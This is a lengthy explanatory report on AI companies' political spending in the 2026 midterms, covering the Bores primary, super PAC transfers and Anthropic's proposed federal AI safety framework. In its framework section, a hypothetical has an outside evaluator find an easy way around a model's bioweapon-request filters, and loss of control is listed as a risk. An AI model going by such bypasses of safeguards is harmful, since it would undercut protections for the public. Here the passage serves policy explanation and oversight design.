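Some staff also gave elsewhere. Leike contributed another $100,000 to each of the network's two party-aligned super PACs, according to FEC data compiled by Transformer. The same data list gifts of $550,000 and $240,000 to Dream NYC, a committee outside the Public First network. These are listed under two versions of the name of Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher. Other employees gave directly to candidates within the legal limits. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic staff appeared to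 favour candidates who wanted stricter AI rules than their opponents, such as Bores and Scott Wiener. Transformer considered the total of these direct donations unusually large and thought they could help campaigns in ways that super PAC spending could not.

Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no tie to Public First Action. He also gave $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor. Shultz (2026) found that donation by searching state databases, since the FEC does not record gifts to candidates for governor, and reported it in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Shultz noted that Brown had only recently begun giving to Republicans, while Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration.

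## March to June 2026: the primaries and the contest over Alex Bores

On 3 March, Texas and North Carolina held the first primaries in which the AI networks had spent money. In Texas the two networks backed candidates in different districts. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican super PAC, spent the most and concentrated on seats where no incumbent was running. By mid-March the AI super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven Texas candidates for Congress, according to the Texas Tribune.

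| Candidate | Backed by | Spent by mid-March | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | American Mission | $747,000 | Won in March |
| Tom Sell (R) | American Mission | $579,000 | Won run-off |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | American Mission | $511,000 | Won in March |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | American Mission | $130,000 | Won when run-off opponent withdrew |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Defending Our Values PAC | $480,000 | Won run-off |
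| Alex Mealer (R) | Defending Our Values PAC | $234,000 | Won nomination |
| Colin Allred (D) | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $150,000 | Won run-off |

According to a count in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), every candidate the Public First network had supported had won by 9 July except Alex Bores in New York, and Leading the Future's only candidate to lose was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. So any candidate either group backed in the May run-offs won.

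Most of the Texas advertisements did not mention AI. American Mission's television ad for Steinmann came closest, promising to "promote and advance American innovation" alongside support for the police and a lower cost of living. The Texas Tribune noted that most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres nearby, which gave both networks a reason to campaign on other issues. The Texas results are therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of AI policy.

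The candidates' views on AI also did not always line up with who backed them. Mealer, whom the Public First network supported, called for uniform national rules and praised President Trump's AI framework, which urged Congress to override burdensome state laws. That position was closer to Leading the Future's than to Public First Action's. Allred opposed preemption, but his opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, had also called on Congress to regulate AI. Johnson complained that Allred's campaign chatbot, which was built on Claude and took the form of his puppy, spread misinformation.

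### A one-point win in North Carolina

In North Carolina's 4th district, Jobs and Democracy PAC backed the Democratic incumbent, Valerie Foushee, against Nida Allam, a county commissioner running to her left. The PAC spent about $1.6 million, nearly three times what Foushee's campaign had raised by 11 February, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. Foushee won by about 1,200 votes. WTVD's *Allam concedes to Foushee in hard-fought Congressional race* (2026) reported an early count of 49.2 per cent for Foushee and 48.2 per cent for Allam.

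Allam said the AI lobby had "bought its first seat in Congress". The margin was so small that the money could well have decided the race. But progressive groups spent nearly $2 million on Allam's side, according to Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee*. Foushee had also beaten Allam in 2022, by a much larger margin.

The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) described the money as coming from "pro-AI groups", although Jobs and Democracy PAC campaigns for regulation and Foushee promised to "regulate AI" in her victory statement. On AI, the candidates disagreed most clearly about data centres. Allam wanted a national moratorium on building them, while Foushee opposed a data centre proposed for the town of Apex but wanted local leaders to decide. Allam made the AI money an issue in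 the race, and her last advertisement attacked Foushee for accepting help from a PAC linked to Anthropic, whose model Claude the US military had reportedly used in its strikes on Iran.

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

New York's 12th district takes in Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the winner of the Democratic primary on 23 June would almost certainly become the next representative. Jerry Nadler was leaving the seat after more than three decades in Congress. The eight candidates included Bores, his fellow state legislator Micah Lasher, Jack Schlossberg of the Kennedy family and the lawyer George Conway.

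Leading the Future had announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress because of his work on the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Bores said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the group's donors had pledged $10 million to the effort. By the summer, however, the group said it supported the law. CNBC reported that Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had wanted a stricter version than the one Governor Hochul signed, with tougher reporting requirements and larger penalties.

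Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill, and Leading the Future did not campaign against him. The difference is easier to understand if the network aimed to warn other politicians, because Bores was the bill's main sponsor and best-known defender. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, when the network singled him out, it promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who threatened American leadership in AI. Bores was also hard to dismiss as ignorant of technology. He was a former computer engineer who had worked at Palantir, a data company that Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, had co-founded.

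### The spending on both sides

For most of the campaign, the attackers had more money. In the table below, the February figures come from Bloomberg Government. The later figures come from Transformer's March article, *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and from the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that each of the two super PACs, Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC, filed in June.

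| Date | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First network, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| 9 June | $6.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Final total | $8.2 million | $12 million to $15 million |

The Public First network thus spent at least $8 million supporting Bores in the final two weeks, about as much as Leading the Future spent against him over the whole campaign. If early advertisements do the most to make an unknown candidate familiar, as danieleth had argued, much of this money came too late to have its full effect.

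Transformer's *Think Big*, a tally of FEC filings, gives Leading the Future's final total as $8.16 million. The Public First network's total is less certain. Politico put it at roughly $12 million shortly after the vote, Citation Needed at $13.2 million in October, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* at $15.03 million on 1 December. Nobody was still buying advertisements for Bores after June, so the difference must come from the records or from how each outlet added them up.

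Late paperwork probably explains part of it. In July the FEC questioned Jobs and Democracy PAC about its reports for April and May. The PAC's treasurer, Jorge Badillo, acknowledged the concern about late filings and promised better procedures in its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026). He also explained that the FEC's software had kept counting a digital advertising purchase that the vendor had fully refunded. The letter covers only the period to 3 June, before most of the money went out, but similar errors may have occurred later.

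The trackers may also combine the filings differently. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its system reads both the rapid reports that committees file within a day or two of spending and the periodic reports that list the same spending again. New amendments replace old versions automatically, but the system could still count an expense twice if it looks different in the two kinds of report. This would make the $15 million figure too high.

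Campbell and Wuthmann, however, found more than $39 million in outside spending on the race, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg for a super PAC supporting Lasher. Subtracting Bloomberg's money, Leading the Future's, and the roughly $6 million that Politico's totals imply other groups spent on Bores leaves nearly $15 million. That fits Transformer's number if outside groups spent very little on the remaining candidates.

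Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, also pledged $3.5 million to support Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). In early June, Transformer also listed $1.9 million from You Can Push Back and $582,000 from Dream NYC. By then, Anthropic employees had given $186,000 directly to the Bores campaign and OpenAI employees had given $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him.

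Anthropic had barred the use of its own $20 million for such spending, but money from its staff very probably helped pay for it. Public First PAC, whose main donors in May and June were Dario Amodei and five colleagues, had given Jobs and Democracy PAC $4.05 million by the end of September. About four fifths of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for and against candidates was on Bores. Most of the rest of its income, $15.4 million, came from Public First Action.

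### Lasher wins

Lasher won with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35, and Schlossberg came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Lasher then promised much the same approach to AI regulation as Bores had.

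Leading the Future had achieved its stated aim, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result among the group's first victories in a competitive election. The race was decided by four points, so $8 million of attacks may have been enough to beat Bores. But Lasher had other advantages. Nadler wanted him as a successor, Bloomberg paid for advertising, and prediction markets already had him well ahead in March. AI money alone is a poor explanation for Bores's defeat, because more than twice as much of it supported him as opposed him. Bloomberg's $10 million and Leading the Future's $8 million together roughly match Politico's figure of $18 million for Bores.

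Supporters of regulation argued that the attacks had helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The March polls offer some support for this, though all of them came from interested parties. Leading the Future's poll and one for Conway's campaign both put Bores at 11 per cent, while Public First Action's put him first with 20 per cent. All three figures were well below his final share.

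It is harder to establish why Bores's support rose. Voters may have resented the attacks, or they may have seen a great many advertisements praising him. The attacks probably caused much of that advertising too, since they gave donors who wanted to counter Leading the Future an obvious race to spend money on. Calvin therefore has a fairly strong case that Bores would have had a much smaller campaign behind him without the attacks, but this does not show that the attack ads themselves won him votes.

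Neither explanation makes the primary a vote on AI regulation. Both leading candidates had supported the RAISE Act, and Lasher, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on new data centres. For that reason Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought it reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Voters may also have given AI little weight. Rogelberg reported that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

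Both networks cared more about how other politicians would react. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told Michigan Public the spending was "a real experiment" in whether this kind of money could sway races. Brad Carson called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought this was spin and told Fortune that Public First Action had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

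Leading the Future's behaviour partly supports Carson. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale. Carson also said that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. This is harder to believe, since OpenAI declined to comment and had begun supporting stricter AI rules, possibly for its own reasons.

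The New York result could still either deter or encourage a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill. Bores faced $8 million in attacks and lost, but he also received far more than that in support. On the same day in Utah, the state legislator Doug Fiefia won a Republican contest for the state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

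### Why the win rates flatter both networks

By CNBC's count in early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had primaries still to come. The Public First network had taken part in 11 races and lost only the one in New York. Their success rates in decided races were about 96 and 91 per cent, respectively.

Much of this success reflects the choice of candidates. Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win their primaries with or without that help. The groups also look for candidates who already agree with them, a strategy that Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described to the Texas Tribune as electing "kindred spirits". A network that picks likely winners will have an impressive record even if its advertisements change no votes. Measuring its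 influence would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

The money probably mattered most in the less predictable races. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf in a crowded contest for an open seat, and Foushee won by one point. The Public First network won ten of its eleven contests but spread its money unevenly. By Citation Needed's October tally, 56 per cent of its spending on congressional races went to Bores, who lost.

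### Public First Action announces $80 million

On 30 June, a week after the New York primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million. The last $20 million had arrived in a ten-day period that began shortly before the vote. In the announcement, which Axios reported, Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

When the group began, Carson had expected to manage with half as much money as Leading the Future. The group now claimed slightly more than the roughly $75 million Politico had counted for Leading the Future, although CNBC put Leading the Future's fundraising at $125 million.

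Outsiders could not verify the $80 million figure. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reported that Public First Action had so far passed just over $11 million to its super PACs. The rest could have been in the bank, committed to lobbying and policy advertising, or subject to conditions like Anthropic's.

Public First Action also funded advertising through Latino Victory Fund, a political committee that supports Latino candidates. The committee spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel in a Democratic primary in Colorado and another $1 million against his opponent, Shannon Bird. The law did not require it to disclose Public First Action's contribution until July. Transformer noted that the arrangement was legal, and that Coloradans had voted without knowing that an AI policy group was behind the support for Rutinel.

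## July 2026: the second $20 million

On 21 July, three weeks after Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, Anthropic announced that it was giving the group another $20 million. It wrote that the case for the policies behind its first gift had "only gotten stronger". As in February, its main reason was the speed of AI progress, but this time it could use one of its own products as the example.

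Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities earlier in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic released it only to a limited group of cyber defenders so they could find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them.

Anthropic warned that similar models in the wrong hands could threaten hospitals and the energy grid. It argued that governments need time to prepare and should start now. In February it had asked mainly for openness from AI companies, but now it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims and enforce safe practices.

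It described the gift as one way to "raise the salience" of the debate, meaning to draw more attention to it. AI still ranked low among voters' concerns, so there was plenty of room to do this. But an issue that matters more to voters in July may also affect how they vote in November, so money that never supports a candidate can still have some effect on an election.

Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on its own lobbying from April to June, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. The $20 million gift was about ten times that amount. The company's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, and met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

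Anthropic wrote that both gifts were "exclusively" for the group's public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election to federal, state or local office. In April its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how it would check that the group complied.

### How the press described the gift

PULSE's *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (2026), a page that summarises news from headlines, lists the Wall Street Journal's headline as "Anthropic Doubles Midterm Spending to $40 Million to Push AI Regulation". The headline gave the correct total and purpose, but most readers would take "midterm spending" to mean money for election campaigns, which the donation's terms ruled out. The phrase is defensible if it means political spending in an election year, especially since Anthropic wanted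 "policymakers and candidates" to propose new measures. PULSE repeated as fact, under a "fact-checked" label, that Anthropic had doubled its midterm spending.

Reuters was more accurate about the gift itself. It called Public First Action a lobbying organisation, quoted the condition, and explained that such groups may run issue advertisements. It also correctly reported that the affiliated committees had backed Pete Ricketts, Brian Poindexter and Kevin Hern, but it mistook the committees' advertising for donations.

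Reuters also mentioned only two of the three affiliated committees. The mistake is understandable, because only two of them advertise. According to Transformer, the third, Public First PAC, had made no independent expenditures by 2 December. A short Axios report correctly mentioned all three super PACs and the condition on Anthropic's money.

Public First Action is a nonprofit, but the confusion continued in September, when Earle (2026) wrote in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic had put its $40 million into "the super PAC Public First Action".

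### What the restricted money could buy

Under the condition, Public First Action could still use the money to lobby Congress and state legislatures without limit. It could also hold educational events and commission polls, which Transformer described as typical work for such groups.

A poll on whether voters want AI companies to test their models would clearly count as policy work. It would be harder to justify using the money for a poll like the one Public First Action released in March, which showed Alex Bores leading the New York primary. A group can use such a poll to persuade donors and voters that a candidate has a chance.

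Issue advertising raises the same difficulty. Public First Action could use Anthropic's money for ads about a bill but not to ask for votes, and many ads fall between the two, such as the group's earlier one praising Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Earle reported that the group also spent roughly $100,000 on an ad promoting Nikki Budzinski, a House Democrat from Illinois who had called government oversight of AI "essential". Such an ad may help an officeholder who is running for re-election even without a request for votes.

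The group had also just launched, on 17 July, a $15 million effort to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic's money could probably support this kind of project, because persuading people of a policy is public education as long as it does not turn into a campaign for the politicians who support that policy.

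### Transfers to the super PACs

Public First Action can pass other donors' money to its super PACs, and it passed on more in the second quarter of 2026 than before. Axios reported that it gave nearly $10 million that quarter to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was advertising heavily for Bores. None of that money came from Anthropic's second gift, which Axios reported was made after the quarter ended.

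The total for the quarter may be higher than the nearly $10 million Axios reported. Before the New York primary, Jobs and Democracy PAC filed a separate report covering 1 April to 3 June. If Axios took its number from the next report, the nearly $10 million may have arrived in June alone.

By 30 September, Public First Action had passed about $24.3 million to the three super PACs. The table uses Transformer's tallies of FEC filings, including *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

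| Super PAC | From Public First Action | Total raised | Share from the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million | $20.7 million | 74% |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million | $8.4 million | 94% |
| Public First PAC | $1.0 million | $4.9 million | 20% |

Unlike the other two, Public First PAC raises most of its money from named individuals and passes nearly all of it on. From April to June it spent only $62,442 on running costs, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Four Anthropic employees and a Google DeepMind engineer gave the PAC $2.4 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, eleven days before the New York primary, it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

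Excluding transfers between the super PACs, about four fifths of the network's super PAC funds came from the nonprofit, whose donors are mostly unknown. Both major parties use the same arrangement, though they depend on it less. Issue One, which campaigns for stricter political finance rules, looked at the four main super PACs working to elect Democrats and Republicans to Congress. These PACs raised $714.6 million between January 2025 and June 2026, of which $197.7 million, or 28 per cent, came from their affiliated nonprofits.

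Transformer found the secrecy ironic because the group listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. But Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave Public First PAC $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." He said he had donated to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

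### Whether the gift freed other money for elections

If Public First Action had already planned to spend other donors' money on public education, it could use Anthropic's gift for that work instead and move their money to elections. The gift would free no money for elections if it paid only for work the group would not otherwise have done.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that all $80 million raised by June belonged to the nonprofit and that only Anthropic had set conditions on its share. Suppose also that the group eventually spends everything it raises, and that the new gift does not change what other donors give. Without that gift, the group might have planned to spend $55 million on education and policy and $25 million on elections, which is close to what it had passed to its super PACs by 30 September. This split is hypothetical because the group has not published its budget.

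| | Without the second gift | Gift pays for work already planned | Gift pays only for new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and policy, from Anthropic | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Education and policy, from other donors | $35 million | $15 million | $35 million |
| Elections, from other donors | $25 million | $45 million | $25 million |
| Total | $80 million | $100 million | $100 million |

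In the middle column, the group still spends $55 million on education and policy, but Anthropic pays for $20 million more of it. Election spending rises by the full $20 million, although no Anthropic money goes to a super PAC. In the last column, the group spends $75 million on education and policy, and its election budget stays the same.

The gift can free other donors' money only to the extent that the group would otherwise have spent it on education and policy. If the group had planned to spend only $20 million on that work, Anthropic's first gift would already have covered it, and a second restricted gift would have freed nothing.

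The tax rule on a nonprofit's primary activity also limits election spending. If it means keeping election work below half of all spending, the group could spend almost $40 million on elections out of $80 million, and almost $50 million out of $100 million. A group already at that limit could therefore move only about $10 million of the freed money to elections, which it could not have done without the gift.

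The results also depend on what the $80 million includes. The announcement, as Axios reported it, did not specify whether the figure covered money given directly to the super PACs. Including that money would make little difference, since outsiders had given the super PACs only about $5 million by the end of September. Double counting would matter more. If the group added up the income of all four organisations and counted its own transfers twice, the nonprofit would have raised at most $55 million, with no more than $35 million from donors other than Anthropic.

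It is hard to tell from the conservative project which case is closer to the truth. Public First Action announced the project four days before Anthropic announced the gift, which suggests that the group would have paid for it anyway. But the group may already have known the money was coming, or it may have had enough left from Anthropic's first gift. It also had a use for more election money. Carson had told CNBC on 9 July that the group had taken part in 11 races and planned to spend in 50 to 60 by November.

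The filings show no great increase in election money after the gift. Known transfers from the nonprofit already totaled about $18.5 million by the end of June, so the super PACs received at most about $6 million more from it by 30 September. There is also little sign of a late surge in spending. By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC had reported $26.4 million in independent expenditures for the whole campaign, less than the $27.8 million they had spent for all purposes by the end of September.

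This makes it unlikely that the second gift led to anything close to $20 million in extra super PAC advertising before the midterms. It does not rule out a smaller effect or one through other committees, such as the Latino Victory Fund, which had received money from Public First Action during the primaries. The gift could also have freed money that Public First Action saved for a later election. The argument may apply more strongly to Anthropic's first gift, which arrived just before Public First Action began sending millions to its super PACs.

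### The money each network had in July

Leading the Future's main super PAC had $31.5 million on 30 June, at least fifteen times as much as the three super PACs in the Public First network combined. Those three had about $2.1 million according to Axios, or $1.8 million according to the Washington Examiner.

Leading the Future's balance had fallen from $51.1 million on 31 March, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). The super PAC raised no money during the quarter and gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Those two committees may not have spent all of it by the end of June, so the whole network probably had more than $31.5 million. Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesperson, told Axios that it would use its resources to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

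Axios concluded that groups working on AI safety were "far behind industry fundraising". That was true of the super PACs, but the comparison leaves out the Public First network's main reserves, which the nonprofit holds until the super PACs need them. If the nonprofit really had raised about $80 million and passed on roughly $20 million, it could still have had tens of millions in July. The amount depends on what it had spent on its own advertising, lobbying and staff, which was not public. Anthropic's second gift added to this reserve but not to the part available for elections.

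Leading the Future's fundraising claims are also hard to check. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios. Transformer could find only $75.5 million in the main super PAC's filings through the end of March. The rest may have been pledges or gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI.

### Reactions

Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's motives. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis think tank, told the New York Post: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Earle reported that some members of Congress also suspected AI companies of using safety to control the market. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, the Wall Street Journal noted similar accusations and the charge that Dario Amodei was a hypocrite for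 warning about AI while making Anthropic's models more powerful. Amodei and the company replied that their concern was genuine.

Mythos Preview gave the charge of hypocrisy some force, because Anthropic was citing the danger of a model it had chosen to build. But even if Amodei were insincere, the vulnerabilities would still be real, and governments would still have to decide what to do about them. Lewis's objection matters more for policy, and its strength depends on whether the rules would cost Anthropic's competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

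In the weeks before the gift, Public First Action's founders made much the same case as Anthropic. Carson told CNBC that powerful models had both benefits and dangers and that companies could not "just release them into the wild with no government concern". Stewart told the Washington Examiner that government had failed to act on earlier technologies and that with AI "the stakes are enormous".

The Wall Street Journal also said the gift could revive Anthropic's feud with the White House, whose position on AI it described as similar to Leading the Future's. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a security risk and briefly shut down two of its models.

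In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026), Campaign Legal Center objected to the spending on both sides. It counted Anthropic among a small group of companies, executives and investors that had together given more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates" who shared their aims. That description fits the $1 million Amodei gave personally but not Anthropic's gifts, because their terms meant they could not lawfully be spent on electing candidates. Campaign Legal Center also objected more broadly that companies with a financial interest in AI rules can spend far more than ordinary people to shape them, through lobbying as well as elections. Anthropic's condition does not answer that complaint, because it allows Public First Action to spend all $40 million on influencing policy.

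## July 2026: the rules that Anthropic and Public First Action were asking for

On 10 June 2026, six weeks before its second donation, Anthropic published the rules it wanted in the *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal written mainly for the US federal government. In July it asked "policymakers and candidates" to propose similar measures.

Until then, Anthropic had asked mostly for openness. The trade news site PPC Land described an earlier Anthropic proposal under which large developers would publish a safety plan and a summary of their tests. Enforcement would have focused on false statements, so a developer could apparently have released a model with alarming test results as long as it published them honestly.

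In February 2026, transparency still came first among the priorities that Anthropic said it shared with Public First Action. The company also wanted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but did not explain what those rules would require developers to do.

By June, California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and test results, so a federal law limited to the same duties would have changed little. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, said the company had supported such state laws but that AI was advancing too fast for them to be enough. The company now also wanted outsiders to check developers' claims and the government to have legal authority to stop a dangerous release.

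### Which companies and dangers the framework covers

Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would apply only to developers that pass both a computing threshold and a financial one. A developer would have to build models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. It would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

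A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 300 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the threshold.

A startup that builds products on another company's model would be exempt. So would a developer with little revenue and a modest research budget, whatever its model could do. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models might become cheaper to train and suggested that lawmakers might later need a threshold based on capabilities. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

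The duties concern four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic pointed to California's frontier AI law for the meaning of "catastrophic". The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework does not cover job losses, which Anthropic addressed in a separate economic proposal published the same day.

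### Tests, reports and outside evaluators

Each developer would test its models for the four dangers and publish a summary of the results. It would also publish a safety framework explaining how it makes decisions about risk, name the executive responsible for the framework, and certify every year that it had followed the framework. When it released a much more capable model, or one with much weaker safeguards, it would publish a system card describing the tests and the model's behaviour.

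The main additions to existing state law were a risk report at least every six months and a review of it by an independent evaluator. The report would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders and any much riskier model that only its own staff use. If it left out internal models, a company could keep its most dangerous system out of public view by not releasing it.

The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would receive the unredacted reports and access to the developer's most capable models. It would then publish its own judgement, including any disagreement about the level of risk. It would have to protect trade secrets and security information, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism.

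Anthropic admitted that few organisations could yet do this work. It also expected some companies to choose the least demanding evaluator. Its suggested remedies were licences and ratings for evaluators, pooled funding so that they need not depend on one developer, and random assignment in the most serious cases. A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

The timing leaves a gap because the proposal does not require the evaluator to finish assessing a model before it goes on sale. Developers would have six months after the law passed to begin working with an evaluator, and would then have to do so "regularly".

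The security duties are meant to stop thieves from undoing all this by copying a model. Companies would have to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that hold them from both outside attackers and their own staff. Companies would also have to hire people to try to break in, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness turned up and whether they had fixed them.

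### Penalties and the power to block a model

Under the proposal, the agency could seek civil penalties from a company that skipped a required test, failed to publish its safety framework or did not report a serious incident. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic proposed no percentages. The proposal would also protect staff from retaliation if they reported problems in good faith.

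Anthropic was more tentative about letting governments block models. It listed this power under "possible approaches", separate from its firm recommendations, and wrote that lawmakers could begin with something lighter. It went a little further in the July announcement, writing that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block" models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

In the version Anthropic described, the agency could act if a company had not completed its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company or bar it from releasing more models until the company fixed the problem. It could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

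Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every remedy and forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic had reason to want that last protection after the Trump administration labelled the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted rules at least as strong as these, and only on the subjects those rules covered. Under this proposal, states could still legislate on child safety and consumer protection, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

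A federal law copied from the framework might loosen New York's deadline for reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, while Anthropic would give them 15 days. Anthropic would let federal law override state law on incident reporting, so Congress could replace New York's deadline with the longer one.

In the second half of the framework, Anthropic asked the government to prepare for attacks that the rules fail to prevent. It wanted companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and wanted stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers. For cyberattacks, it proposed a reserve of spare control equipment for power grids and water systems. It also wanted the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws, each within seven days. Anthropic proposed much less for loss of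 control, and wrote that this needed far more research.

### How the rules would apply to one model

The rules would apply to a company with $800 million in annual AI revenue that trained the 300-billion-parameter model from the calculation above, because the company would pass both thresholds.

The company's tests show that the model could help someone with some training in biology make a dangerous virus. The company adds filters that block such requests and concludes that little risk remains. It then publishes a system card and puts the model on sale, which it can do without anyone's approval.

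An outside evaluator then gets access to the model and the full reports. After several weeks, the evaluator finds an easy way around the filters and publishes a review concluding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. This finding gives the agency grounds to act. If lawmakers have chosen the court-based option, the agency sues for a fine and a ban on the company's next model until the company repairs the filters. The agency can also ask the court to restrict the existing model, but only if it treats the case as extreme. If catastrophe seems imminent, a temporary order could take effect at once and would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

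If the evaluator agrees with the company that the risk is small, and lawmakers have also barred the agency from acting on its own opinion, the agency cannot intervene even if government scientists disagree. If the company had earned only $300 million and spent $600 million on research, the framework would not have covered the model at all, although the danger would be the same.

### Chip exports and distillation

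The framework would bind developers subject to US law, but Chinese companies also build powerful models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) set out what the company wanted the United States to do about them. It described two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028 and democracies set the norms for AI. In the other, Chinese developers have nearly caught up, and the Chinese Communist Party uses their models for surveillance, repression and hacking.

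Anthropic thought the outcome would depend mainly on advanced chips. It cited an analysis predicting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Anthropic estimated that the best American models were only "several months" ahead. It attributed the small gap to the talent of Chinese researchers and two ways of getting around the American restrictions.

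The first was access to chips that China is not allowed to buy. Some were smuggled in, and US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Other chips stayed outside China. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

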